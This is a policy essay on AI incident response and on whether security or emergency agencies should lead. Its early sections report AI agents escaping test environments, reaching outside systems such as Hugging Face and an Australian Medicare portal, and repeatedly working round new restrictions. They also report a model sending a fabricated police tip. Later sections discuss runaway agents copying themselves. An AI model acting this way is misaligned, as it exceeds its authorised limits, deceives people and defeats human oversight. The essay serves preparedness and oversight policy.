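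METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such cases, for instance by checking whether a particular training run rewarded the misbehaviour. Few detectives or relief planners would know how to do this work, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says could take weeks or months.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI told the Australian government about this on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the gap at 84 days.

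OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any point after it noticed the access. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have restricted access and checked its records, but only if it knew that something was wrong. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a role Australia has had since 2023 to lead the response to major cyber incidents, was an obvious candidate for the lead, but no official can respond to an incident they don't know about. Unless Australian staff spotted the access themselves, the choice between a security lead and an emergency-management lead would have made no difference for twelve weeks, whether OpenAI discovered the access late or was slow to report it.

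Other cases also took months to surface. Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The Philadelphia case is especially difficult for a rule that assigns incidents by cause, because the accident looked to the police like ordinary police work.

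Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. The co-founder thinks the true number is probably over 80, but that is a personal tally, and Mitiga sells protection against such incidents.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October three American agencies published joint guidance on incidents like these. The standards institute NIST (through its testing centre, CAISSI), the National Security Agency and CISA recommended ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance is most useful to companies testing unreleased models "with reduced safeguards" (CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*), as OpenAI was doing in July.

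The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. It occurs when one or more agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that maintain human oversight. If the agents only come close to doing so, the event is a "near-miss".

In an ordinary cyber incident, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, as National Law Review explains. CISA's first AI exercise, in 2024, still used the older idea, with a definition, quoted by SecurityWeek, that covered threats to an AI system, to connected systems or to the information they held. The two kinds of incident can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the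 target. A control incident can also happen without hacking. For example, an agent might move physical machinery or make a payment without permission.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

- *Prepare.* Limit what agents can reach, build ways to stop them quickly, and hold drills. Senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to start.
- *Detect.* Define what each agent may do, watch for anything else, and keep agents away from the monitoring.
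- *Respond.* Preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.
- *Recover.* Before restarting, check that the improved controls would have caught the incident.
- *Report.* Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised. Report cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement where the law requires it, and share details of control incidents with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily.

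The recovery stage might have helped OpenAI in early July, when testing resumed within two days and the agents soon found another way onto the internet.

The main weakness for an official in the first hours is the word "uninstructed", because a company may need days to find out whether an agent was instructed. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The same damage would be a control incident if the agent had acted on its own initiative. The response stage is sensible in either case, because somebody has to stop the agent and investigators need the evidence.

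Human error creates another difficult case. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. If the testers told the models to break into something, the models were arguably following instructions, and the mistake was human.

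All ten practices are voluntary, and none of the three agencies can punish a company for ignoring them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in court. They are also written for organisations that run agents. The Mitiga co-founder complains that they offer little to victims that weren't testing an agent at the time, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia.

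Still, a standards body, an intelligence agency and a civilian cyber agency agreed on one procedure. More broadly, NIST aims to add AI to existing incident plans rather than start again, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). But it may soon split its main guide in two. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. A hospital whose AI system had started deleting records would then have to choose between the two parts before it knew whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction.

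Finding the cause will probably remain slow. Experts at a NIST workshop in May said an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators can't always recreate what happened, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services.

### When to declare an emergency, and who decides

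The October practices describe what a company should do but don't define when an incident becomes a public emergency. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and governments had no common way to analyse the risk.

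Even the definition of loss of control varies. Somani and colleagues say control is lost when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Hugging Face break-in might meet that definition, because oversight failed and the same abilities could have done far worse damage. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Two officials with the same facts could therefore disagree about whether to declare an emergency.

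Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and a set of warning signs, and want developers to write and practise escalation procedures. In another RAND report from 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning for a loss of control was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need first. These proposals would help people raise the alarm sooner, but would do less to settle which agency should respond.

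*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals more directly with who decides. It separates *adversarial* cases, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from *accidental* ones, in which humans lose control for other reasons, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow. Both kinds are accidents in the sense used in the rest of this discussion, because no person intended them.

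For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock markets use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Whoever sets the trigger level has in effect made the decision months earlier. Adversarial cases call for escalation instead. Officials authorise each step, with more senior officials authorising the more drastic ones, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

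The level of the decision also depends on how much of society the response would disrupt:

| Scale of the response | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one data centre | Automatic cut-off installed by the operator | Developer or operator isolates the system |
| Limits on networks or computing across a country | Regulators order a shutdown, or a cut-off prepared in advance trips | Officials with national-security authority |
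| Widespread shutdown of power or other essential services | The highest political leaders, since a false alarm would be disastrous | The highest political leaders |

Nobody has tried this scheme in a real emergency, and Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases will overlap. The Hugging Face case has features of both an accident and an attack. It looks accidental because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control. But they kept finding ways round new restrictions, as an adversary would. When OpenAI repaired its systems in early July and restarted testing, it was in effect resetting a circuit-breaker. It needed to keep the agents shut down until it understood them.

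Gruetzemacher's distinction weakens the idea that attacks belong to security agencies and accidents to everyone else. An AI system that adapts to each countermeasure may call for the careful authorisation that security agencies use against human enemies, even when no human attacker is involved, while a runaway trading system might only need someone to switch it off.

Gruetzemacher also argues that governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with relatively little political difficulty. That seems right for a switch inside one company, but a national cut-off would be much more controversial because a mistake could disconnect hospitals.

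### One blackout under three arrangements

A hypothetical case makes the delays easier to compare. An AI agent balances a regional grid, and eleven other utilities use the same agent. At six o'clock on a January evening, it starts disconnecting lines on the regional grid, and two million people lose power. Operators can see that the agent gave the commands, so they take it offline and run the grid by hand.

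The next day, an engineer finds a strange paragraph in a maintenance record that the agent had read just before the failure. It might be a hidden instruction from an attacker. After a week, specialists establish that the paragraph was harmless and that the agent had exceeded its task without anyone telling it to.

The table shows how this case would unfold if the FBI ran everything, if FEMA ran everything, and if the FBI led on the cause while FEMA led on relief. In all three versions, each agency has only the powers it had in December 2026.

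| Time | Security lead | Emergency-management lead | Divided lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Investigators secure the logs and look for an intruder. Local crews begin relief under their own plans. *Delay:* warning the other eleven utilities, because a warning might alert a suspect. | Hospitals get generators and the public gets advice. *Delay:* deciding whether the other eleven agents are dangerous, because nobody on the team can judge. | Relief and investigation start together. *Delay:* warning the other utilities, because each leader may assume that the other is doing it. |
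| One day | The strange paragraph looks like evidence of a crime. *Delay:* restoring the grid's computers, which investigators want to leave untouched. | Engineers restore the computers quickly but may wipe the logs. *Delay:* understanding the paragraph, while FEMA waits for advice from CISA and CAISSI. | Investigators want the computers untouched and relief managers want them working. *Delay:* waiting for senior officials to settle the dispute. |
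| One week | There is no offender to arrest. *Delay:* finding the fault, after six days spent looking for a person. | Power is back. *Delay:* confirming the cause, because FEMA can't make the developer hand over evidence. | The FBI no longer has a crime to investigate. *Delay:* finding someone to take over, because no agency investigates AI accidents. |

The most dangerous delay comes in the first hour, when a second grid could fail in the same way. CISA could warn the other utilities under any of the three arrangements, if the leader shared what it knew. The utilities could respond even faster with a circuit-breaker, an advance agreement that when one of them reports a serious failure, all of them switch the agent off and run their grids by hand. They wouldn't need to know whether it was an attack. But manual control in midwinter might itself cause power cuts, so the utilities and their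 regulators would have to decide beforehand how many false alarms they could tolerate.

If the paragraph really was an instruction from a foreign state, the security lead looks much better, since its investigators had protected the logs and were looking in the right place from the start. The emergency-management lead might have destroyed the best evidence. The divided lead would still have lost time to the argument over the computers, but the FBI could keep the case without a handover. No arrangement is best in both versions, and all three are slow to protect the other eleven utilities in the first hour. The divided lead does at least start relief and the investigation together, whatever the cause.

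When a plane crashes in the United States and the cause is unknown, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation at first. The FBI takes over if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that a crime may have caused the crash. Congress wrote this rule into law in 2000, four years after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island. The FBI and the board had both investigated that crash for 16 months before the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. The board eventually concluded that a fuel tank had exploded.

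A similar rule for AI would set out who leads while the cause is unknown and when the lead should change. Handling AI incidents would also require an equivalent of the safety board that employs engineers who understand AI and has the legal power to get evidence from developers.

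## Can governments prepare for AI events whose likelihood is unknown?

A safety board for AI would need engineers, money and legal powers before the first disaster, and governments usually decide how much to spend on such preparations by estimating how likely the disaster is. Nobody can reliably estimate that for AI. Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. RAND declined to give any probability in its assessment for Homeland Security.

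It is hard to know how planners should use the experts' figures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. They surely overlap, so the survey implies a lower figure. Its examples of catastrophe also range from a loss of $100 billion, roughly the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to more than a million deaths.

### Starting with the attacker or with the odds

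Security agencies usually start with the attacker, asking who might want to do harm and whether they have the means. In *An Assessment Methodology, Models For National Security Systems*, Guild describes a threat as a combination of a source, its motive and its capability, such as a skilled criminal gang that wants money. This kind of *threat assessment* works well when a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal model weights, because analysts can study the service's aims and past thefts.

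Assessing threats by motive and skill works poorly for AI accidents, because a faulty AI agent running a power grid has no motive. Misuse is also hard to assess when the attacker's skill comes from an AI tool. A group that couldn't plan a serious cyberattack last year might manage it with this year's open model, without any recruitment or purchases that an analyst would notice. Even for human attackers, *Danger Zone*, an article from West Point's counter-terrorism centre, argues that the United States needs to modernise how it assesses terrorism risk.

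Emergency managers more often use a *risk register*, a government list of possible emergencies ranked by likelihood and impact. The ranking doesn't depend on motive, so the same list can include floods and bombs. In 2025 the British government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5–25%, according to the National Audit Office. Scientists can check that estimate against records of past solar storms. They have no past cases of losing control of AI to count, so any likelihood a department entered for that would be an opinion.

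### Would a 1% chance make the list?

Britain's risk register is a good test case because the government publishes much of its method. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment that ministers rely on. The register contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. They then place it in one of five bands for likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and one of five for impact.

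Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The current guide only partly supports this. Officials assess malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years because these change quickly, but they assess accidents and natural hazards over five. The guide gives no minimum likelihood, and the two works that Mengesha and colleagues cite at this point date from 2018 and 2021. The classified method may still have a minimum.

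The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood in the 2023 register as the chance that a scenario happens at least once in the period. If an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any decade, with the same risk each year, its likelihood over *n* years is 1 − 0.99^(*n*/10).

| Period | Chance of the catastrophe | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1005%, or about 1 in 1,000 | About 100 times the reported floor |
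| Two years, if it is an attack | 0.201% | Barely inside the 0.2–1% band |
| Five years, if it is an accident | 0.501% | Well inside the 0.2–1% band |

A 1% chance per decade would therefore be well above the minimum. However, using two different periods means that an attack gets a lower score than an accident that is equally likely in any given year. An official who expected AI to cause a blackout but didn't know whether it would be deliberate would need two entries with different figures.

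Timing could still keep the catastrophe off the list. If the entire 1% chance falls in the second half of the decade, when AI systems may be more capable, the chance over the next five years is zero. Officials following the method strictly would start preparing for an accident five years ahead and for an attack only two years ahead, which leaves little time to pass a law and train a team. They might also leave out the worst version of an event because it is highly unlikely. For example, a department could plan for an AI agent that disrupts hospitals for a day and ignore one that nobody manages to stop.

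### AI as a long-term pressure

The register of emergencies has no separate entry for AI. The government separates *acute* risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from *chronic* risks, which cause damage gradually over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) explains that chronic risks usually call for policy changes rather than an emergency response.

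In February 2026 a parliamentary question raised the possibility of including loss-of-control scenarios in the next register. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the existing register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. The guide published in July still classes AI as a chronic risk. Eight days later, the Prime Minister broke up the science department. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, and the AI risk register presumably moved with it.

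The label is awkward because ministers don't assume that AI will change gradually. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said in March that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress.

The government has a reasonable defence for not giving AI its own entry in the register. AI often makes an existing danger worse, and departments have to show how chronic risks affect the emergencies they plan for. The 2026 register also has new entries for a failure of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and a cyberattack on the water supply. If a faulty AI agent blacked out a region, relief workers could use the plan for a power cut, and the lack of a separate AI entry would barely hinder them.

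The people who had to stop the agent would lose more, because without an acute AI entry, no lead department has to write a worst case for a runaway agent, work out who could shut it down or rehearse doing so. The classified assessment may contain such a scenario, since officials withhold a few highly sensitive risks from the public version. But Jarvis answered by pointing to the science department's register as the place for loss of control.

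### The wrong pandemic

Official reviews had questioned Britain's method well before AI became a pressing concern. Behr reports in *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?* that in 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks doubted the government's long-term planning and warned that the country was not ready for a major threat. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2023 and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another.

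The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but plans built around it did not allow for people who spread the disease without symptoms. A plan to isolate the sick, for example, does little about infected people who feel well.

Covid is an imperfect argument against estimating likelihoods, because officials had correctly judged a pandemic to be one of the country's most serious risks. But they prepared mainly for one version of it. A government could make the same mistake with AI even if it knew the exact probability of a loss of control. It might prepare for an agent in a single data centre and then face one that had copied itself to several countries.

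The pandemic is also evidence that general planning is not enough on its own. Britain had an all-hazards system in 2020 but still struggled, because testing and isolation had to suit the particular disease.

### What Britain has changed

The UK government has broadened its pandemic planning to cover an unknown "disease X" and all five routes by which a disease can spread. According to its 2026 report on the Resilience Action Plan, it is also reviewing the method behind the security assessment, partly so that a risk can have more than one scenario, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027. These changes could help with AI, but only if officials first accept that AI can cause a sudden emergency.

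Outside scrutiny has grown more slowly. The Inquiry wanted an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the country was. Ministers refused to hand responsibility for their plans to an outside body and promised panels of independent experts instead. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026.

The most important change for AI is probably to the *National Capabilities Assessment*, an internal review of whether the government could respond to the emergencies it plans for. The 2026 review covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team also looked for weaknesses in the assessment (red-teaming). The government says it is dealing with the problems that came up, but the public doesn't know which capabilities did badly.

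This review is closer to what AI requires than a ranking by likelihood, because officials look at what the government can do. However, they test each capability against planning assumptions drawn from the reasonable worst cases. They might find too few generators for a long blackout, but they would have no reason to check whether anyone could find every copy of a runaway AI agent unless the assumptions included one. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only active British route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency, and note that no public body is responsible for working out what such an emergency would require.

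### Planning by capability

In *capability-based planning*, officials collect a wide range of scenarios, work out which abilities the government would need in each, and favour abilities that are useful in many of them. They don't have to decide which scenario is most likely. The American catastrophic-risk Act similarly requires planning that focuses on the damage rather than the cause.

Mengesha and colleagues adapt the method to AI in five steps:

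1. *Choose scenarios for variety.* They use four classes of event: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and accidents, and AI-related cyber incidents. For each class, they pick three ways in which events can differ, each with two options. Cyber scenarios, for instance, vary by whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. Three such choices give eight combinations, and the planner looks for a scenario to fit each, which guards against lopsided lists like the American one.
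2. *List the capabilities.* Each one pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "an AI system in use". The full list has 65.
3. *Ask three yes-or-no questions.* Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared it in advance? Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?
4. *Score the effects.* Raters give one score from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and another for side effects, where 3 means severe or lasting harm. They keep the two apart so that a powerful but destructive measure doesn't look like a mild one.
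5. *Apply a decision rule.* A cautious government could count only measures that help without serious side effects, while one that feared the worst could count only those it couldn't do without in an existential disaster.

Timing affects the scores in step four. Disconnecting an agent on the first day might work well, but after a month the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Raters therefore score a capability at the earliest point when it is needed, a government acting in good faith would agree to use it, and it could still reach its target.

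### A small matrix worked by hand

The table applies the method to the three disasters compared earlier: an engineered outbreak, a cyberattack on the grid and a runaway agent in hospital and utility computers. The ratings are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number rates effectiveness and the second rates side effects. A star means the response would fail without the capability, and a dash means it is not needed for that disaster.

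| Capability | Outbreak | Grid attack | Runaway agent | Helps without severe side effects | Decisive without severe side effects | Helps and has no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate the response | 2/1* | 2/1* | 2/1* | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Backup power for hospitals | – | 2/1* | 2/1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Cut off the AI system | 1/1 | 2/1 | 3/2* | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
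| Shut down a region's networks | – | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last three columns count the disasters in which a capability passes each rule. "Helps" requires an effectiveness score of at least 2, and "decisive" requires a 3. The first two rules also require a side-effect score of 2 or less. Cutting off the AI system passes the first rule in the grid attack and the runaway case but not in the outbreak, because disconnecting it does little once people are infecting one another.

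Coordination does best under two of the three rules. A government that cared only about decisive measures would choose to cut off the AI system instead. Shutting down a region's networks would work against the agent, but it fails all three rules. It fails the first two because it could disconnect the hospitals the government was trying to protect, and the third because the response could succeed without it.

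The counts don't show whether a capability needs advance preparation, which the government must know to decide how soon to start. Someone has to buy generators before a blackout, and a legislature has to create any new power to cut off an agent before officials can use it.

Because the table is so small, changing a score or the choice of scenarios can change the results. If cutting off the agent also took down a cloud service that hospitals depended on, the side-effect score for doing so might rise to 3, and no measure would pass the decisive rule. Backup power looks useful partly because two of the three disasters involve computers or the grid, and it would look much worse in a table of three outbreaks.

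Choosing scenarios therefore still involves judging their likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues admit that weighting every scenario equally is itself a choice. A planner could give likelier scenarios more weight, but would then need the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on their own collection of scenarios. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves rather than asking a large panel of experts. They say they don't hold strongly to the results. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. With 28 scenarios, one person rating all 65 capabilities would have to assess 1,820 combinations, making up to five judgements for each, which probably explains why a small team stopped early.

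Organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. When only decisive measures counted, however, containing an AI system already in use passed in the largest share of scenarios, 32%, while organising institutions passed in 4%.

In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities also needed preparation because a government generally could not improvise them in time. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62% of the combinations of capability and scenario, followed by concentration of power at 57%, biological events at 38% and cyber events at 36%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that existing institutions can already do part of the work for biological and cyber events.

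Mengesha and colleagues found that responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. They conclude that a government's whole response could fail if it lacked one. If so, gradual improvement might help little until nearly all the capabilities were in place.

That conclusion needs caution. Raters could call a capability necessary if the response would fail without other measures that depend on it. A single chain of steps could therefore lead them to call several capabilities indispensable. For example, a government might have to detect an agent before containing it, and contain it before restoring hospital computers. But even if it failed to find every copy of the agent, it could still save lives by keeping some hospitals running. On the other hand, nobody rated the remaining 52 capabilities, and some of those might be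 indispensable too.

Mengesha and colleagues also compared their scenarios with five possible futures for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. In their first assessment, every scenario could happen in at least two of the five. Most fitted a future of rapid AI progress, and only 14% were compatible with the one called "Slow Burn". The pilot therefore still depends partly on forecasts, because a minister who expected slow progress could reasonably give most of the scenarios less attention.

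Even a fuller set of ratings wouldn't be enough to set a budget. The scores rank capabilities but don't show whether £50 million would do more good spent on hospital generators or on engineers who can trace a runaway agent. To decide that, ministers would need costs, an idea of how much each purchase would help, and at least a rough estimate of how likely the AI events are.

### What this implies for the choice of home

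The results on coordination favour general emergency management. A central office that can bring departments together is useful whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty AI agent or something nobody has identified. In Britain, the Cabinet Office already leads the National Capabilities Assessment and could add AI scenarios to it without waiting for agreement on their probability. Adding them would not be enough, however, because in March 2026 a UK parliamentary committee found that responsibility for different parts of national security was unclear and that the Cabinet Office's oversight might not be strong enough.

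The need for containment is an argument for relying on specialists. Mengesha and colleagues identified four capabilities that only existential scenarios required, and all four involved containment, whether of computing power, models, AI systems in use or infrastructure. Few emergency planners know how to do this. Angela Eagle, Britain's security minister, made a similar point about emergencies in general when she defended the lead-department model to the National Resilience Committee in July 2026. She argued that a single national body would have to deal with everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge".

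Her argument doesn't show that the specialists should work in a security agency. Intelligence analysts are the right people to judge what a hostile state intends, but an AI testing institute or a cloud company may know more about stopping an AI agent. The pilot can't settle this, because Mengesha and colleagues rated what a government would need to do, not which organisation would do it best.

The lack of preparation weakens the case for security agencies and the case for emergency management equally, because choosing a lead agency would not supply the missing powers or engineers. If responding to a loss of control would require 12 separate capabilities, any lead agency would depend on companies and other departments for most of them.

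Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. That is a sensible way to avoid arguments in the first hours, but it does not fit well with their tentative finding that scenarios within one class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes. For example, loss of control could involve an agent confined to one company's servers or an AI system that many people already depend on. The first might require engineers with access to the servers, while the second might require a minister willing to disrupt essential services.

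## How secrecy affects reporting, oversight and cooperation

Whether a security agency or an emergency management agency leads, it will depend on information from others. OpenAI told Australian officials about an AI agent's entry into the Medicare portal twelve weeks after it happened. A company might report sooner if it trusted the government to keep its secrets, but officials who promised confidentiality may then be unable to warn a hospital.

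Some of this information has to stay secret. A spy who reports that a foreign state plans to steal a model could be killed if exposed. A full account of how a model helped someone make a nerve agent would help the next person who tried. A report about a faulty model may also show competitors how the company built it.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking an agency's work. In 2002 American intelligence agencies had to judge why Iraq was buying thousands of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets, and inspectors later concluded that these experts were right. The public version of the assessment mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. A similar mistake in the NSA's classified test of hacking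 ability could go unnoticed, because researchers outside government can't examine the test.

Few local responders hold security clearances, so most cannot read classified warnings. Intelligence agencies can write a second version for them without the secret details. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies publicly described how Chinese hackers had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks. Security agencies can therefore warn the public, but someone must first decide that the warning is worth the risk to the source.

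### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called *securitisation*. A leader or institution presents something as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, they can take emergency measures that the normal rules would forbid. The threat need not be real, because the theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat.

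Later scholars pointed out that securitisation also happens through routine office work and surveillance, without any declared emergency. American AI policy fits that description fairly well. The June order compelled nobody to act, but it gave an intelligence agency the job of judging commercial products by a secret standard.

*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) applies the theory to human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species. Sears thinks these are security matters, but that governments should aim to protect humankind instead of the nation. He warns that treating them as national security problems "could even exacerbate" them. For example, a government that sees its best AI model as a weapon might hide an accident from other countries with similar models. In later work, he argued from twentieth-century cases that states had failed to remove such dangers because they put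 national interests first.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that security thinking can easily move away from its national focus. They worry that a small group of powerful states would decide what "humanity" needs. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but measures against risk could continue indefinitely because there is always another risk. They argue from the history of the idea, not from any record of what governments have done about AI.

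The usual reply is that some threats warrant exceptional measures, as a highly lethal epidemic might. Floyd's *Symposium introduction* sets out five conditions for resorting to them, which she adapted from just war theory. The threat need not come from an enemy, so an AI accident could qualify. The table applies her conditions to two hypothetical measures.

| Condition | Forcing a data centre to shut down a runaway agent | Classifying every report of an AI accident |
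|---|---|---|
| A real threat to survival, with a high enough probability | Met if the agent is endangering hospital patients | Met only for the few reports that would help someone cause mass harm |
| Something that deserves protection | The patients | The public, but not a company's reputation |
| A sincere intention to protect it | Met if officials have no other purpose | Not met if officials want to avoid embarrassment |
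| More good than harm | Depends on what else runs in the building | Doubtful, because utilities would miss warnings |
| A better chance of success than milder measures | Met if the operator has failed or refused to act | Not met if officials could remove the dangerous details and publish the rest |

The conditions are more useful for judging individual measures than for deciding whether security agencies should manage AI as a whole. The first condition is hard to apply to loss of control because nobody knows how probable such a loss is. Ian Loader, a criminologist responding to Floyd, adds that officials often deny they are doing anything exceptional, so they may dispute that the conditions apply to them. Floyd also requires officials to end the measures, ideally in public, once the threat has gone, which seldom happens with classification.

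### Safety or security in Britain

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, ministers insisted that little had changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" and that other programmes dealt with bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told UKAuthority that it had worked on security from the start.

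Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Fortune (2025) that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute could now go unaddressed. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had accused the government of downgrading its standards. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that advanced AI models have weaknesses that make them risky in defence work.

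The concern about scope has a factual basis, because Kyle had ruled out work on bias. Bias matters to someone denied a loan by a biased system, but it has little to do with catastrophes. The institute still works on loss of control, though Fortune had asked why it stopped. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on keeping AI systems under human control. It also still publishes results, including its comparison of open and closed models on hacking, so its work did not become secret when it was renamed.

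### An intelligence chief in charge

Jay Clayton's appointment to lead the Super Intelligence Force raises harder questions because his office is part of the intelligence community, which works largely in secret. He now leads discussions on domestic technology and the economy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). US lawmakers have long tried to keep foreign intelligence out of domestic affairs, for example by denying the CIA police powers at home.

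Clayton's defenders cite his personal qualities more than his office. One, quoted in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), called him "hyper-competent". He spent over three years regulating financial markets, where companies have to disclose a great deal. Fortune reported that the Force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, which would be odd for a purely secret body. Clayton may also let AI companies set up their own body to write and enforce safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have a similar body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

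The worry that the Force will hide AI dangers is still a prediction. In its first case, the visa applications, the Force warned the companies in public. A better test will come in February, when its report is due and the White House has to decide how much of it to publish.

The evidence is firmer for two other concerns. One is that the Force has to promote AI while guarding against its dangers. Its charter requires it to plan responses to threats while preventing excessive regulation, according to tv3.lt's Lithuanian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Clayton argues that the two aims go together because the country that leads in AI will be best placed to deal with the risks. That may be true of the risks from a rival's weapons, but a race also gives everyone a reason to skip tests.

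The other concern is capacity. By August 2025 Clayton's office had lost nearly 30% of its staff, and it then merged its biosecurity and cyber threat centres into other units, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community*. When a senator asked Clayton to restore the centres, he promised only to look into it. An intelligence chief would need those specialists most for AI misuse involving biological and cyber threats.

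### Do people report more to a body that can't punish them?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognised that people would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the reports. The system works like this:

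1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it, call the person if they need more detail, and then remove anything that would identify them.
3. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds reports to a public database.
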